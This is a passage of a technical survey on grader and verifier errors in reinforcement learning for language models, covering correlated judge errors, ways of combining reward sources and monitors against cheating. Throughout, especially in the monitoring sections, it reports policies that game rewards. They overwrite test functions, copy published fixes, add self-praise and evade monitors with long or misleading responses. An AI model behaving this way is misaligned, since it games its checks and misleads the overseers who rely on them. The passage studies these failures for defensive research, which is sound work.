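so $J_1$ is 0.8 and the first grader's accuracy is 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the other accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates, so the calculation also has to assume that the graders do better than chance.

Real graders usually have different false-positive and false-negative rates, so three graders have six error rates, and the share of good responses is a seventh unknown. The three graders' verdicts can combine in eight ways. Because the eight frequencies sum to one, they provide seven independent numbers, which is just enough. Two graders provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

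The standard method for estimating graders' error rates when the right labels are unknown comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. It starts with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each grader's error rates from that guess. It then uses the error rates to revise the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

### When graders share mistakes

The calculation fails badly when errors are not independent. Suppose the first grader is a test suite with an accuracy of 0.9, and the other two are judges with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7. If their errors were independent, both judges would be wrong on 6% of responses. Suppose instead that they are both wrong on 14%, which is a correlation of 0.44. They then agree on 78% of responses instead of 62%, and the same calculation gives these results:

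| Grader | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 90% | 76% |
| First judge | 80% | 96% |
| Second judge | 70% | 81% |

The calculation treats the judges' extra agreement as a sign of accuracy. Because the tests disagree with both judges, it rates the tests as the least accurate grader, even though they are the most accurate.

Something similar may happen with real judges. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining the verdicts of small language models. On two preference datasets, PKU-Better and PKU-Safer, a simple majority vote was right about 70% of the time and Dawid and Skene's method only 55%. Dawid and Skene's method beat the majority vote on three of the other four datasets, but without labels a developer would have trouble telling which method was more accurate on a given dataset.

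### Nine judges and about two votes

If nine judges made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be much more reliable than any one judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the tasks were natural language inference, where a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from their most common label.

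Kohli then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors and averaged it over all pairs. The number of effective votes comes from a standard result about averages. If $k$ votes each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\bar\phi$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\bar\phi\right].$$

The same variance would come from a smaller number of independent votes, namely

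$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

On the first dataset, MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges gave 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
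| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

For the last column, Kohli measured how often each judge made each kind of mistake on easy, medium and hard items, then simulated a panel of judges with the same error rates voting independently. The real panel scored well below the simulated one on every dataset. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. Picking the best judge requires labels, so a developer without labels could not be sure of choosing one that does better than the panel.

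Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they seemed. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and their shared answer was wrong on 9.1% of those. If the judges' errors were independent, that rate would be about 0.02%.

Some of the shared "errors" may reflect ambiguous questions. On 22 of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators chose the most common answer. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and because RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses, has fixed labels.

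Choosing judges from different companies lowered the average correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 within a family to 0.39 between families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46.

### Accuracy against independence

Newer judges are more accurate, but their remaining mistakes overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench. Their average accuracy was 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth only 1.41 independent votes. The judges averaged only about 30 mistakes each, so the confidence interval for the correlation is wide (0.42 to 0.68), but even its lower end is above Kohli's average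 on MNLI.

Five small open models, each with two prompts, had a much lower correlation of about 0.2 and provided about 3.5 effective votes. The correlation between the frontier judges and the open ones was lower still, at 0.07. A mixed panel of six frontier judges and five open ones had 3.83 effective votes, about twice as many as the six frontier judges alone.

Low correlation between judges' errors helps, though, only when the added judges are also accurate enough. A judge that answers at random makes errors that are independent of the others', but it adds no information. On RewardBench, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences where the frontier judges were much less accurate, the mixed panel had the most accurate majority vote of the panels tested (71.3%).

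Average correlation can also make a panel of judges appear to improve when it is getting worse. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a few judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable.

Shared errors also make comparisons between models look more certain than they are. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of responses produce 1,000 votes, but those votes are not independent. When Hossain and colleagues treated such votes as independent on one category of RewardBench, 79% of their random samples showed a significant difference. Treating each pair as one observation reduced this to 52%. The two tests almost always agreed on mathematics, so the size of the problem depends on the task.

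### Better ways of counting votes

Kohli argues that the problem lies in the judges and that no method of combining them can fix it. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting judges by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. A third method, which weighted judges using the correlations between them, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than an ordinary majority vote on AlphaNLI.

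The formula for the number of effective votes describes an average that weights every vote equally, so a different weighting could do better. If three of nine judges favour long answers and the others don't, giving those three less weight could remove much of the shared error.

CARE tries to do this without labels. It assumes that judges' scores depend on the quality of the response and on a few hidden influences, such as a liking for length. It first computes the inverse of the covariance matrix of the scores, which shows how closely two judges' scores are related once all the other judges are taken into account. It then splits the matrix into two parts:

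$$\Theta = S - L$$

Here $S$ has few non-zero entries and represents direct links between particular judges, while $L$ represents influences shared by many judges. For numerical scores, CARE treats the strongest shared influence as quality and weights the judges by how closely they follow it. For yes-or-no verdicts, it uses $S$ to sort the judges into three groups whose errors should be roughly independent, then solves for the hidden factors much as in the three-grader calculation above.

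Zhao, Shin and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 judges of up to 14 billion parameters. CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores, and its error across them was about 15% lower than that of averaging the judges' scores. The headline reduction of 26.8% is relative to a majority vote on one dataset, where averaging already does much better than the vote. The three-group version of CARE beat every existing method on five of the six datasets with verdicts or preferences.

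These results are more encouraging than Kohli's but don't contradict them. CARE's judges were small models that left more room for improvement, and its main results don't include a comparison with the best single judge, the baseline that beat Kohli's panels. CARE also has to assume that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If every judge favors confident writing, that influence could be confidence instead.

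CARE's results on near-empty answers show this limit. When the answers were stock openers like those that fooled individual judges earlier, a majority vote accepted 44% to 67% of them, depending on the string. CARE reduced this to zero for two of the six strings but still accepted 37% to 50% for the other four, which would be enough for a policy to exploit.

### Errors that cluster within a group

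A single grader's mistakes can also be correlated. The responses in a GRPO group all answer the same question, often in the same form, so if a checker can't parse one of them, it probably can't parse the rest.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured the intraclass correlation of a checker's errors across 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematics questions. This correlation is 0 if errors within a group are no more alike than errors in different groups, and 1 if the checker is either right about every response in a group or wrong about every one. The estimate was 0.53, so by the formula for effective votes, eight responses carry as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

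The overall figure could be too high because hard questions produce groups with many errors and easy questions produce groups with few, which creates a correlation even if the checker's mistakes on any one question are independent. Xin acknowledges this but does not separate the effect of difficulty from any real dependence between mistakes on the same question. The calculation also relies on the checkers' verdicts and the answer key instead of human labels, and the paper doesn't make clear how it distinguishes a wrongly rejected answer from one that was simply wrong.

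Clustered errors are not necessarily worse for training than scattered ones. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects one right answer in eight. If the rejections are scattered, about two-thirds of the groups with eight right answers contain at least one rejection, and GRPO pushes the policy away from the rejected answers. If the rejections come in whole groups, one group in eight provides no training signal and the other seven are unaffected. This fits Plesner and colleagues' finding that flipping whole groups did less harm than flipping individual responses. However, clustered errors may remove the training signal from the same questions every time they come up.

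Because errors cluster by question, a developer auditing a checker gets a much better estimate of its error rate by labelling one response to each of 800 questions than by labelling eight responses to each of 100.

### Watching the gap during training

Disagreement is most useful as a warning when one grader supplies the reward and a second, held-out grader scores the same responses without affecting training. A common measure is the difference between their average scores. For yes-or-no verdicts, this equals the share of responses that only the training grader accepts minus the share that only the held-out grader accepts. In the opening table, with the judge as the training grader, the gap is 20 − 10 = 10 points. The gap can be zero even if the graders disagree often, so plotting the two shares separately is safer.

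The trend in the gap between the training grader's scores and the held-out grader's is more informative than its size. A strict held-out grader produces a gap from the first step, so a constant gap may only reflect that strictness. A growing gap suggests that the policy is moving towards responses that the training grader overrates. It could also mean that the policy is producing good answers that the held-out grader underrates, so someone has to read a sample of the responses to tell which is happening.

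Ray shows in a toy setting that the gap between two checkers can be large. A simple search over response templates, guided only by a faulty mathematics checker, reached an average reward of 0.97, but a stricter checker accepted only 15% of the responses. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar problem in a more realistic setting, where the exploitation rate rose under a weak medical judge.

An outside grader is even more important when the reward itself measures agreement. Some methods use the most common answer among the policy's own responses as the answer key, so the policy can raise its reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it is right. Gupta and Joshi report a run with such a method in which accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

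The warning fails if the held-out grader also accepts the trick. If the policy uses a trick in a share $s$ of its responses, and the training and held-out graders accept it at rates $f_1$ and $f_2$, the trick adds $s(f_1 - f_2)$ to the gap. For example, if 80% of responses use the trick and the graders accept it 90% and 85% of the time, the gap grows by only 4 points, although 72% of all responses receive an undeserved reward. Liu and colleagues' gold judge failed in this way. Results from Kohli and from Hossain and colleagues suggest that using a held-out judge from another company offers only weak protection.

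### Do different kinds of source make different mistakes?

Judges with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with two classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Part of the overlap may come from how the graders read the rating scales, since Jev and the LLM judges were stricter than the human raters on six of the seven datasets with graded scales.

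A judge can also make the same mistakes as the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model marks the wrong answer as correct. The overrating was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. A policy trained with such a judge could therefore earn reward for repeating the judge's mistakes and lose reward for answering correctly where the judge is wrong.

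Programs and language models have more obviously different weaknesses. Xin compared several checkers with human labels and found that none was best for every type of answer. On answers that were small numbers, a rule checker with numerical tolerance was right 99.2% of the time and a model trained to grade was right 97.9% of the time. On answers that ended with a full stop, the rule checker was right 75.0% of the time and the model 86.7%. The model graded a smaller sample with a larger share of disputed answers, so the exact differences are uncertain.

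Huang and colleagues' mathematics results, described earlier, give a rough estimate of how far a program's errors overlap with a model's. Their small reasoning model rejected 24% of right answers overall, but about 51% of the right answers that Math-Verify had rejected. If the two figures describe similar responses, the correlation between the graders' false negatives was about 0.17. This is well below the 0.39 to 0.56 between strong judges, although correlations tend to be lower when one grader errs much more often than the other. The two graders' errors were far from independent, but the model still accepted about half of the right answers that Math-Verify had rejected.

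In software, the evidence comes mainly from combining graders. Jain and colleagues chose better patches by using tests and a trained model together than by using either alone, so at least some of the two graders' mistakes must have differed. CARE also got its best result on one question-answering dataset after adding eight small grading programs to its judges. However, GPT-4o wrote those programs, so they may partly reflect its criteria for a good answer.

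Graders of different kinds can still fail together if they rely on the same information. A string matcher and a judge given the same wrong answer key will both reject the right answer. Tests and a rubric based on the same misleading bug report can approve the same wrong patch. A source with separate evidence, such as a user who runs the repaired program on a real file, is more likely to expose such errors.

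## How can several sources be combined in training?

If a correct patch and an incorrect patch that passes the tests both earn a reward of 1, the training algorithm can't use the reward to distinguish them. A second source helps only if it scores the two patches differently. Most methods for combining sources target one kind of error, and some make another kind worse. Gupta and Joshi found no method shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

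### Why one reward cannot separate hacks from correct work

Moya and colleagues study a checker that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let $p$ be the probability that the checker accepts a response, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Training raises $p$, but $q$ can rise at the same time. The policy becomes less accurate whenever

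$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

The left side is the accuracy lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks. The right side is the accuracy gained because more responses pass.

Whether $q$ grows depends on how the policy's parameters link the different kinds of response. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. Each gradient points in the direction of parameter change that makes its kind of response more likely. Hacks gain share when

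$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, because hacks contribute more to each update when they are more common.

Suppose a policy has only three possible responses, one of each kind, and a separate parameter for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is $2q$, so hacks gain share only if they make up more than half of the accepted responses. A language model's responses share parameters, which can lower this threshold. In one of the paper's simulations, hacks started at 30% of accepted responses and still gained share, while accuracy rose and then fell. When hacks started at 10%, accuracy kept rising.

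Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the training record alone whether there are any hacks. If some of the accepted responses were actually wrong, the checker would still have given the same rewards, so the record would be identical. For the same reason, no correction based only on that record can guarantee fewer hacks without risking correct responses. A penalty for drifting from the original model has the same limit.

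In the proof, any accepted response can turn out to be wrong, however obviously right it looks. In the CHERRL experiments, an agent that read the logs identified when exploitation began. This does not contradict the proof, because a monitor that recognises an empty answer as worthless is using outside information.

### Correcting the update with audits

The outside information in the paper comes from audits, which show whether an accepted response is correct. The simplest correction would be to make the hacks that audits find less probable, but this could also make correct responses less probable, because the two often share most of their text.

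Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. If $g$ is the gradient of that rate and $p_A$ is the probability of the audited hacks, the correction is

$$u = -\lambda\left(I - \frac{g\,g^\top}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right)\nabla p_A,$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Because it leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, any probability it takes from hacks goes to correct responses. This reasoning fails if the checker also rejects correct responses, since probability could then move among three groups instead of two.

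One experiment tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B with a task of replacing digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. After training with ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% of responses were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when audits covered every accepted response, and 95.2% when audits covered a quarter of them.

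This is a large effect, but the task was very favourable because the hack was simple, the audits were never wrong, and the model had seen many correct answers and hacks in earlier training. When nearly every response passes, auditing a quarter of accepted responses means auditing nearly a quarter of all the policy's responses. That may be practical for a slower program but not for a person.

### A second opinion on rejected answers

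Rule-based mathematics checkers mostly make the opposite error, rejecting right answers. In training runs by Xu and colleagues, the checker wrongly rejected an average of about 20% of responses at each step. After 12 passes through 5,000 questions, it had rejected at least one right answer to about half of them.

TinyV sends the answers that a rule-based checker rejects to a small language model, which can overturn the rejection. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model has 1.5 billion parameters, and TinyV raises scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and adds 6% to the time per training step. A similar arrangement by Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

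Whether a second opinion improves $J$ depends on the mistakes it adds. Suppose the rules reject a fraction $a$ of right answers and accept no wrong ones. If the model recovers a fraction $s$ of those rejected right answers but also accepts a fraction $f$ of wrong answers, then $J$ rises by

$$a\,s - f.$$

If the rules reject 14% of right answers and a model that rechecks the rejections recovers half of them, rechecking helps only if the model accepts fewer than 7% of wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's rate of accepting wrong answers (its false-positive rate) is unreported. This rate also has to stay low throughout training. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the policy learned to fool the fine-tuned model that did the rechecking.

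### Correcting for a known error rate

Cai and colleagues send a small verifier only about 10% of the rules' rejections, to estimate the rules' false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers they reject. For example, if the rules accept 300 of 1,000 responses, and the verifier finds 7 right answers in a sample of 70 rejections, about 70 of the 700 rejected responses are probably right. The false-negative rate is then about 70 out of 370, or 19%.

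The training algorithm can then correct for the errors. If both error rates are known, replacing the assigned reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

gives the intended reward on average. The price is extra variance. With both error rates at 40%, $J$ is 0.2, so an accepted response gets 3 and a rejected one gets −2. A right answer still averages 1 and a wrong one 0, but individual rewards are far from those averages. GRPO's own normalisation would also cancel the correction, because it subtracts the same number from every reward in the group and divides by another. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the correction after that step. A second version of their method needs only the false-negative rate, which is the one that the small verifier estimates.

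Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rules alone with real graders. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated error rates from labelled examples, used a similar correction with reward models, and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics. Modest gains are plausible if the errors are mostly random, because GRPO's updates then point in the right direction on average even without a correction.

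These corrections assume that every right answer has the same chance of rejection and every wrong one the same chance of acceptance. When Zhu and Kang put a model's own mistakes into the answer key, the correction that needs only the false-negative rate failed even with the true rates. An average error rate can't fix this, because the checker rejects every right answer on some questions and none on others. Nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger.

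### Ranking responses within a verdict

A reward model can also give different scores to responses that a checker scores the same. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared several graders on 750 responses to problems whose answers are hard to verify.

| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| String matcher | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify, version in VERL | 68.4% | 0.0% |
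| Math-Verify, separate library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

AceMath-7B-RM is a reward model that counts an answer as right when its score is above a threshold. The same model rarely accepted wrong answers in an earlier example from Gupta and Joshi, so a reward model can evidently look strict or lenient depending on the responses and the threshold. At threshold 7, AceMath-7B-RM did worse than the better version of Math-Verify on both kinds of error, so it would be a poor replacement for the rules.

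Their method, HERO, uses the reward model only to rank responses that got the same verdict. Within each question's accepted responses, and separately within its rejected ones, HERO rescales the model's scores to a number $u$ between 0 and 1. The reward is then

$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u, & \text{the checker rejects} \\ 1-\beta+2\beta u, & \text{the checker accepts.}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.2, rejected responses get rewards between −0.2 and 0.2, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.8 and 1.2. The two bands do not overlap as long as $\alpha+\beta$ is less than 1.

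Adding the two grades can break this order. If the reward model gives an accepted response a score of 2 and a rejected one a score of 6, adding a verdict of 1 or 0 makes them 3 and 6, and training favours the rejected response. Tao and colleagues found that combining the signals directly tended to make training unstable. On hard-to-verify tasks, a policy trained from Qwen3-4B-Base scored 66.3 with HERO, 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. Shum and colleagues' reward for coding agents also prevented a failing patch from outranking a passing one, and it beat either source alone.

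The bands give less protection when the checker rejects every response to a question. Only the reward model's scores then separate the responses, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a narrow band doesn't make the advantages smaller. Training could therefore reinforce a trick that fools the reward model on hard questions. A wrongly rejected answer also stays in the lower band, so HERO can rank it above other rejected answers but not above a wrong answer that the checker accepted.

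Weighted sums can still work. The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict what a terminal, website or other environment will return after an agent's action. The reward combines a language-model judge with a rule-based checker in a ratio of 9 to 1, and the team reports that training converged stably. The team introduced the checker partly because the policy learned during training to add praise to its predictions, such as a claim that an operation had filled in every field correctly.

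It is unclear how much the checker helped, because the team also narrowed the judge's criteria and removed everything except the prediction from its input. If the ratio applies to each response, a failed check lowers the reward by at most 2.5 points out of 25. Raising the judge's average rating by one level on its five-level scale adds 4.5 points, so enough self-praise could outweigh a failed check.

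### Using a step-level model only when everything fails

VeriGate, a method by Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), restricts the second source further by using a process reward model only when the answer checker rejects every response in a group. Without the reward model, such a group would give the policy no training signal.

Gupta and Joshi report that this avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the step-level model supplied the whole reward. In that case, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. A likely reason for the improvement is that once a policy can sometimes solve a problem, it gains nothing from an impressive but wrong solution.

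Early in training on hard problems, the step-level model may still dominate. With eight attempts, all eight fail 85% of the time if each has a 2% chance of success, and 17% of the time if each has a 20% chance. If a trick made the policy worse at solving problems, more groups would fail completely, and the step-level model would gain influence. VeriGate also doesn't correct the answer checker's mistakes, including any wrong answer that it accepts.

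### Taking the lowest of several scores

An older approach is to train against an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. Coste and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles help reduce overoptimisation, in which a policy keeps raising a learned score after quality has stopped improving. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, and Moya and colleagues cite that paper to support the point that such defences can leave a grader's errors unresolved.

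Combining graders helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three graders each accept a bad response 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three accept it only 0.8% of the time, but the rate stays at 20% if their errors are identical. Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes, so more judges of the same kind may add little protection. Training makes this worse because the policy can learn to produce responses that fool every grader, much as Rentschler and Roberts's policy fooled most of their four evaluators.

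Caution also costs good responses. If each of the three graders rejects 10% of right answers independently, requiring all three to accept rejects 27%.

### Reviewing tasks and trajectories

A judge can improve a test-based reward by screening the training tasks instead of grading patches. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team had an agent inspect each bug-fixing task before training and decide whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. The agent agreed with human labels better on the instructions than on the tests, where the best F1 score was 81 out of 100. Training on the tasks that passed improved results on two of three software benchmarks and made little difference on the third. Screening addresses errors in the task specification, which a second grader following the same specification would repeat.

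The team also reviewed how its coding agent earned its rewards. A monitor recorded the agent's commands, network access, version-control operations and edited files, and reduced the reward when it found a suspicious pattern, such as opening the original fix online. Periodically, another agent read new trajectories, especially those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and added any recurring shortcut to the list of patterns.

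The table compares policies trained without and with the monitor. A "clean" pass is one that does not trigger it.

| Benchmark | Clean passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |

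On average, clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53% and flagged passes fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The last column, which adds the other two, shows that the monitored policy passed fewer tasks overall, as expected if the monitor had stopped some successful cheating. The 20-point gain in clean passes is not necessarily a gain in ability, because the unmonitored policy gets no credit for tasks where it copied a published fix but might have been able to write one itself.

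The larger problem is that the same monitor was used to train the policy and to decide which passes were clean. A policy that found a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would appear to have improved. Adding new patterns during training makes this less likely, but human reviewers who had not seen the list would give a better estimate of how much cheating remained. The experiment is still useful evidence about an agent in training, a setting in which Gupta and Joshi say verification has not yet been studied.

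### Penalising or discarding suspected cheating

Once a monitor flags a response, the developer can reduce that response's reward or leave it out of the update. Researchers compared these options by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems. The model's code could overwrite the function that ran the tests, and the prompt named this function but did not say that the model could replace it. Before this training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its responses. Without a monitor, the model discovered how to cheat within about 100 steps in every run, and the trained models cheated 79% of the time.

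With a perfect monitor, either penalising or discarding flagged responses almost eliminated cheating. With less accurate monitors, penalties were more reliable. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs that discarded flagged responses and in only one run that penalised them. When monitors were equally accurate, discarding harmed the policy's programming ability less, because penalising an innocent response teaches the policy to avoid whatever that response contained.

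The difference probably arose because some responses overwrote the tests but also solved the problem. The monitor did not count these as cheating, so they kept their reward. Discarding the responses flagged as cheating did nothing to discourage overwriting, and it spread. Penalizing them discouraged overwriting in general.

A penalty must be large enough to allow for cheats that the monitor misses. If a successful cheat gains $R$ and the monitor catches a fraction $c$ of cheats, the penalty $P$ must satisfy

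$$cP > R$$

for cheating to pay less than an honest failure. In these runs, passing the tests earned 3 points and the penalty was also 3. With a monitor that caught 90% of cheats, cheating still gained an average of 0.3 points, and in one such run it took over. A penalty above 3.33 would have removed that advantage.

The kind of mistake a monitor made seemed to matter more than how many it made. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right only about 80% of the time during training, but penalties based on it kept cheating at 0%. With a simulated monitor that was wrong at random 10% of the time, cheating averaged 15%. There were only three runs with each monitor, and one run accounted for most of the 15% average.

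Some policies may also have learned to evade the monitors. In runs where cheating took over, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from the start to the end of training. A language-model judge made more mistakes on long responses, and in one run the policy's responses became unusually long and its cheats went undetected. In another run, which used the probe, cheating responses contained more unnecessary comments and misleading explanations, but this evidence is only suggestive because a language model was used to find the pattern in the outputs.

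According to Gupta and Joshi, Wu and Tang also used the policy's internal activations. Wu and Tang found a direction associated with taking shortcuts and reduced the advantage of responses that scored high on it. This cut Phi-4-mini's cheating rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised its success rate from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the same direction only when the trained model wrote its answers was much less effective, leaving the cheating rate at 72.3%.

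Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, and each used one task or a few models.

### Occasional checks on the policy's own votes

Using the policy's own majority answers as the answer key can work well at first. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. If two of eight responses agree on a wrong answer and the other six give different wrong answers, the two are wrongly rewarded, but the six are correctly marked wrong. This protection disappears as training makes the responses more alike. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

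JURY-RL, the proof-based system whose results almost matched those from an answer key, combines voting with an independent check. It takes the most common answer among the policy's responses and tries to prove it in Lean before using it to assign rewards. Only that answer needs a proof, so the compute-intensive check runs once per question instead of once per response. This guards against a wrong answer that many responses share, but not against errors in translating the answer into a formal statement.

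Other forms of occasional checking can also help. Gupta and Joshi report that labelling 20% of problems prevented collapse when the developers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random. In a separate study, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-based verifier accepted were right. Using its verdicts to weight votes still beat an ordinary majority vote in all 15 comparisons, but using them to discard answers did harm. Countering the "python" collapse in Egashira and colleagues' study took much more checking, with a perfect grader on every second step.

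### Graders that look for evidence or abstain

The methods above mostly combine verdicts that graders have already reached. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets a grader collect different kinds of evidence about a computer-use agent's work. After the agent stops, the grader inspects the application and writes a list of requirements. It then chooses what to examine, such as a screenshot, a saved file or a database record.

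The grader can use an agent's statement that it has finished to decide where to look, but not as proof. It marks a requirement as met only if direct evidence supports it, and as unmet only if two separate checks contradict it. If an essential requirement remains unresolved and none has failed, the grader abstains. Lù and colleagues tested web judges that accepted agents' claims too readily, and these rules address that problem.

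Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a judge that looks at screenshots and with a model-written program that checks the final state.

| Environment | Wrong runs accepted: screenshot judge | Wrong runs accepted: written program | Wrong runs accepted: VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

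VeriCUA did not achieve this simply by rejecting more runs. Even with abstentions counted as rejections, it accepted more successful runs than the screenshot judge on AndroidWorld (87.9% against 69.7%), slightly fewer on OSWorld and the same share on ScienceBoard. However, the labels came from the benchmarks' own evaluators, and Dong and colleagues' audit showed that OSWorld's evaluators sometimes reject valid work. The agents and the graders also used the same Gemini model, so they may have made some of the same mistakes.

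Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA only as a grader of finished runs. In training, a developer would have to decide how to score a run when VeriCUA abstains. Counting abstentions as failures would withhold reward from successful work that is hard to check. Leaving abstentions out of training would let an agent avoid a bad score by making its failures hard to check, much as Cursor's model avoided negative rewards by making broken tool calls.
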